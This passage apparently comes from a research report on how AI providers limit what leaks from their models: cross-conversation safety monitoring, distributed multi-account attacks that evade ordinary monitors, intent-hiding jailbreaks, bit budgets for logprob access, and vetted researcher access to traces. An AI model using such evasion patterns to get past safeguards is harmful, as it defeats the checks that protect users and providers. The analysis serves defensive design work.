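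Providers also combine evidence from different conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. The tests covered discussions of self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, discussed earlier, found that grouping similar requests from all users worked better than ordinary monitoring against attacks spread over several accounts. Accounts that slowly collect a secret may be harder to link, because each of their questions can look harmless.

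The provider also infers the user's intent. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) shows that people can write requests that obscure this intent, though the answers they get are somewhat worse.

### Different limits for different disclosures

A provider can disclose more for some queries than for others. Google once set a separate limit on requests for token probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on its developer forum, a user reports that after three calls they got an error message about a daily maximum for such requests. They could leave out the probabilities or try again the next day. The user called the feature unusable, so a limit this low is hardly better than withdrawing it.

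A provider can use the budget to set a less arbitrary limit. With 10 bits a day, it could allow 100 ordinary queries at 0.05 bits each and nine more that return probabilities at 0.55 bits each, for a total of 9.95 bits. Nine a day could be enough for a developer who needs probabilities for a few difficult cases, but not for one who needs them for every answer.

Identity checks are the other way to give some customers more access. They make it harder for an attacker to open extra accounts, and OpenAI already uses them for summaries. Researchers who want to test a provider's safety claims have the best case for seeing full traces. A provider could give vetted researchers access to a version of the model without any operator's prompt or customer data. Its traces wouldn't contain those secrets, but they could still help someone find jailbreaks or copy the model.
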